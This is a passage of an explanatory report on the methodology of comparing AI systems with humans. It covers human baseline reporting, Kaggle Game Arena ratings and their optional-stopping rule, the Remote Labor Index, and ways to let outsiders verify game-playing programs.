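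Cowley and colleagues were responding to claims based on very little evidence. One study had tested a single person and claimed that a program outperformed humans at classifying images.

They tested their principles on 134 people recruited online, who learned to recognise computer-generated objects, chosen so that nobody could benefit from having seen them before. Blurry reminder images kept the test from depending on memory. On hard trials with five examples of each object to learn from, the program got 79.6% right and people got 71.9%, so someone who published only that comparison could have called the program superhuman. With only one example of each object, the program got 36.7% right and people got 70.4%.

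The conditions for the human participants can matter just as much. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on questions about images. Thirteen models scored higher than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

Even the second group did not perform as well as people can. On one set of questions about small details in large images, they scored 61%, while the published human score was 99%. The two tests used different formats, but a fixed-size screen probably made some details impossible to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or describing their score as limited by the display.

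Few researchers report conditions like these. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human score. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

A 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which came with a reporting checklist, found related problems. As Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise it, researchers used small or convenient samples, gave people and models different questions, and left out any measure of uncertainty. (Wei is also an author of the newer paper.)

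Romero and colleagues propose measuring "human level" against the whole world's population. If a share p of all people could answer a question, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a constant that sets the size of each level. With B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Almost nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers ask language models to extrapolate from the people who did take a test. The scale would stop developers from treating a group of graduate students as "humans" in general. But it is less useful for claims about the best players, since most of the world's population has never played Stratego.

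Other proposals give developers a form to fill in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Under the standard, developers with no human comparison should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with this standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

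*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a machine-readable template in which developers fill in every field or explain why they left it empty. A missing item, such as the number of excluded games, would then be easy to notice.

### Kaggle's Game Arena

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle launched in 2025, tests general-purpose language models at games but does not compare them with people. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) mentions human experts only as commentators. One of them, Doug Polk, played against Claudico in 2015.

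*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models played ten games, including chess and heads-up no-limit hold'em, in which each match lasts 100 hands. The system can repeat a starting position with the sides swapped, as in mirrored poker. The table gives the leading Elo ratings with 95% intervals. The chess results run to November 2026. The poker results end in early October, before Gemini 4 Carbon joined.

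| Rank | Chess (39 models) | Rating | Poker (28 models) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 (1,608 to 1,687) | GPT-6 Astra | 439 (418 to 458) |
| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 (1,422 to 1,496) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 (403 to 433) |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 (1,400 to 1,467) | GPT-5.5 | 412 (396 to 431) |
| 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,399 (1,352 to 1,438) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 (367 to 392) |
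| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 (1,334 to 1,406) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 (362 to 391) |

In each game, the weakest model has a rating of 0, so the ratings are not comparable with human ratings. To support a claim about how the models compare with people, Kaggle would have to include human players, or at least programs whose results against people are known.

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly the best of these models at chess, with an expected score of about 75% against the runner-up. In poker, GPT-6 Astra's lead implies that it would win about 53% of matches against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rating intervals of the top three models overlap. The poker ratings depend only on which model finished ahead after 100 hands, not on how many chips it won.

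To identify what played, a claim needs to name both the model and its harness, the software that presents the game to the model and reads its moves. A model's rating depends partly on the harness. When Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with an updated harness, the models' overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Some of the change may come from new opponents, since the ratings of 15 models that kept their old setup also changed, by −27 to +19 points.

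The number of matches has varied too. Before the first chess ranking, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Afterwards, according to Chessdom, the organisers described "40+ matches per pairing". Readers could notice the difference only because Google had published its plan.

The current system plans up to 40 chess matches or 200 poker matches per pair, but it often stops early. About every four minutes, it re-estimates its confidence, q, that it has ranked the two models in the right order. When q is above 0.95, it keeps only a fraction of the planned matches:

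fraction kept = 1 − (20 × (q − 0.95))³

At q = 0.98, it keeps 78%. If later results lower its confidence, it schedules more matches.

This is optional stopping, although the developers disclose the rule and use it to save money, not to announce a winner. The rule cut the number of matches by 62%. Plomecka and colleagues warn that q is meant for scheduling matches and is not a true probability. In their simulations, the order was right for 99.87% of the pairs with q above 0.95, but most of the simulated models differed widely in strength. For two nearly equal models, the repeated checks could still stop play after a lucky run. The published intervals come from resampling the completed matches, which does not correct for this early stopping.

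### The Remote Labor Index

Most kinds of paid work have no champion to test an AI against. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the work of AI agents with work that professionals have already done. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, along with the instructions and files for each job. They added projects from other sources and kept 240 in all, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

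An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. The private test set has about 230 projects, so the standard error of that result is about 3 percentage points.

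Matching the original work counts as a pass, so a second freelancer whose work was always just as good would score 100%. A score of 50% would therefore not mean that an agent was level with freelancers. Real freelancers would presumably score below 100%, and readers cannot tell how close 41.3% is to human level without knowing how far below. Even a perfect score would support a claim only about experienced freelancers on these kinds of project, not about the best people in each field. The projects also leave out work that requires dealing with other people.

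The result also depends on the evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. Agreement on the projects that at least one evaluator passed would be more informative.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how language researchers use human judges, found that papers often leave out important details, and it offers 20 criteria as a minimum template for reporting. Its advice applies more to the Remote Labor Index than to chess, where the rules decide who won.

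### When champions are scarce or expensive

Hiring a champion is not always expensive, though champions are scarce and developers may object that they cannot get one. Pim Niemeijer earned $1,300 for his 20 games against Ataraxos. Game Arena's matches cost $1.44 million at the prices the AI companies charge for their models, so a series like Niemeijer's would have added about 0.1% to the bill. Go and poker professionals can cost far more, as the $200,000 prize pool for the Libratus match shows.

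Developers can also save a champion's time by first testing the program against several strong players with public ratings, and approaching the champion only if it beats them convincingly. They can then use a power calculation to check whether the champion can spare enough games for a useful result. If no champion agrees, they can still publish the earlier results and claim only that the program beat the players it faced.

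When the result is a finished piece of work, buying old samples is cheaper than commissioning new ones. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 per sample, while the projects in their final set had originally cost an average of $633. Buying old samples does not work for a game in which each move depends on the opponent's.

### When releasing the program would help cheats

Brown and Sandholm had a good reason to withhold Pluribus's code, since it could have helped people cheat at poker. But developers who withhold code can still publish other evidence that lets readers check their claims.

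Developers can publish full game records, as the Generals.io developers did with their replays. For poker, they could also publish the probability that the program gave to each action at each decision in the match, for every hand it could have held. Outsiders could then repeat the AIVAT correction without access to the program itself.

The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 projects private so that nobody can train an AI on them, but it has released 10 examples and the code for its evaluation platform. The developer of a game-playing program could similarly publish the code that runs the matches and calculates the results, while keeping the program itself on a private server.

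Outsiders can also test a program without a copy, as people did when they played Cepheus online. If the program could help people cheat, its developers could admit only approved testers, limit how fast they can play and keep a record of every game. An independent tester could use the program's fingerprint to confirm that the server was running the version that played the match.

The attacker that beat KataGo needed about a million games, so a tester who can play only a few hundred on a website is much less likely to find a similar weakness. At least one outside group therefore needs nearly unlimited access, under an agreement not to share the program.
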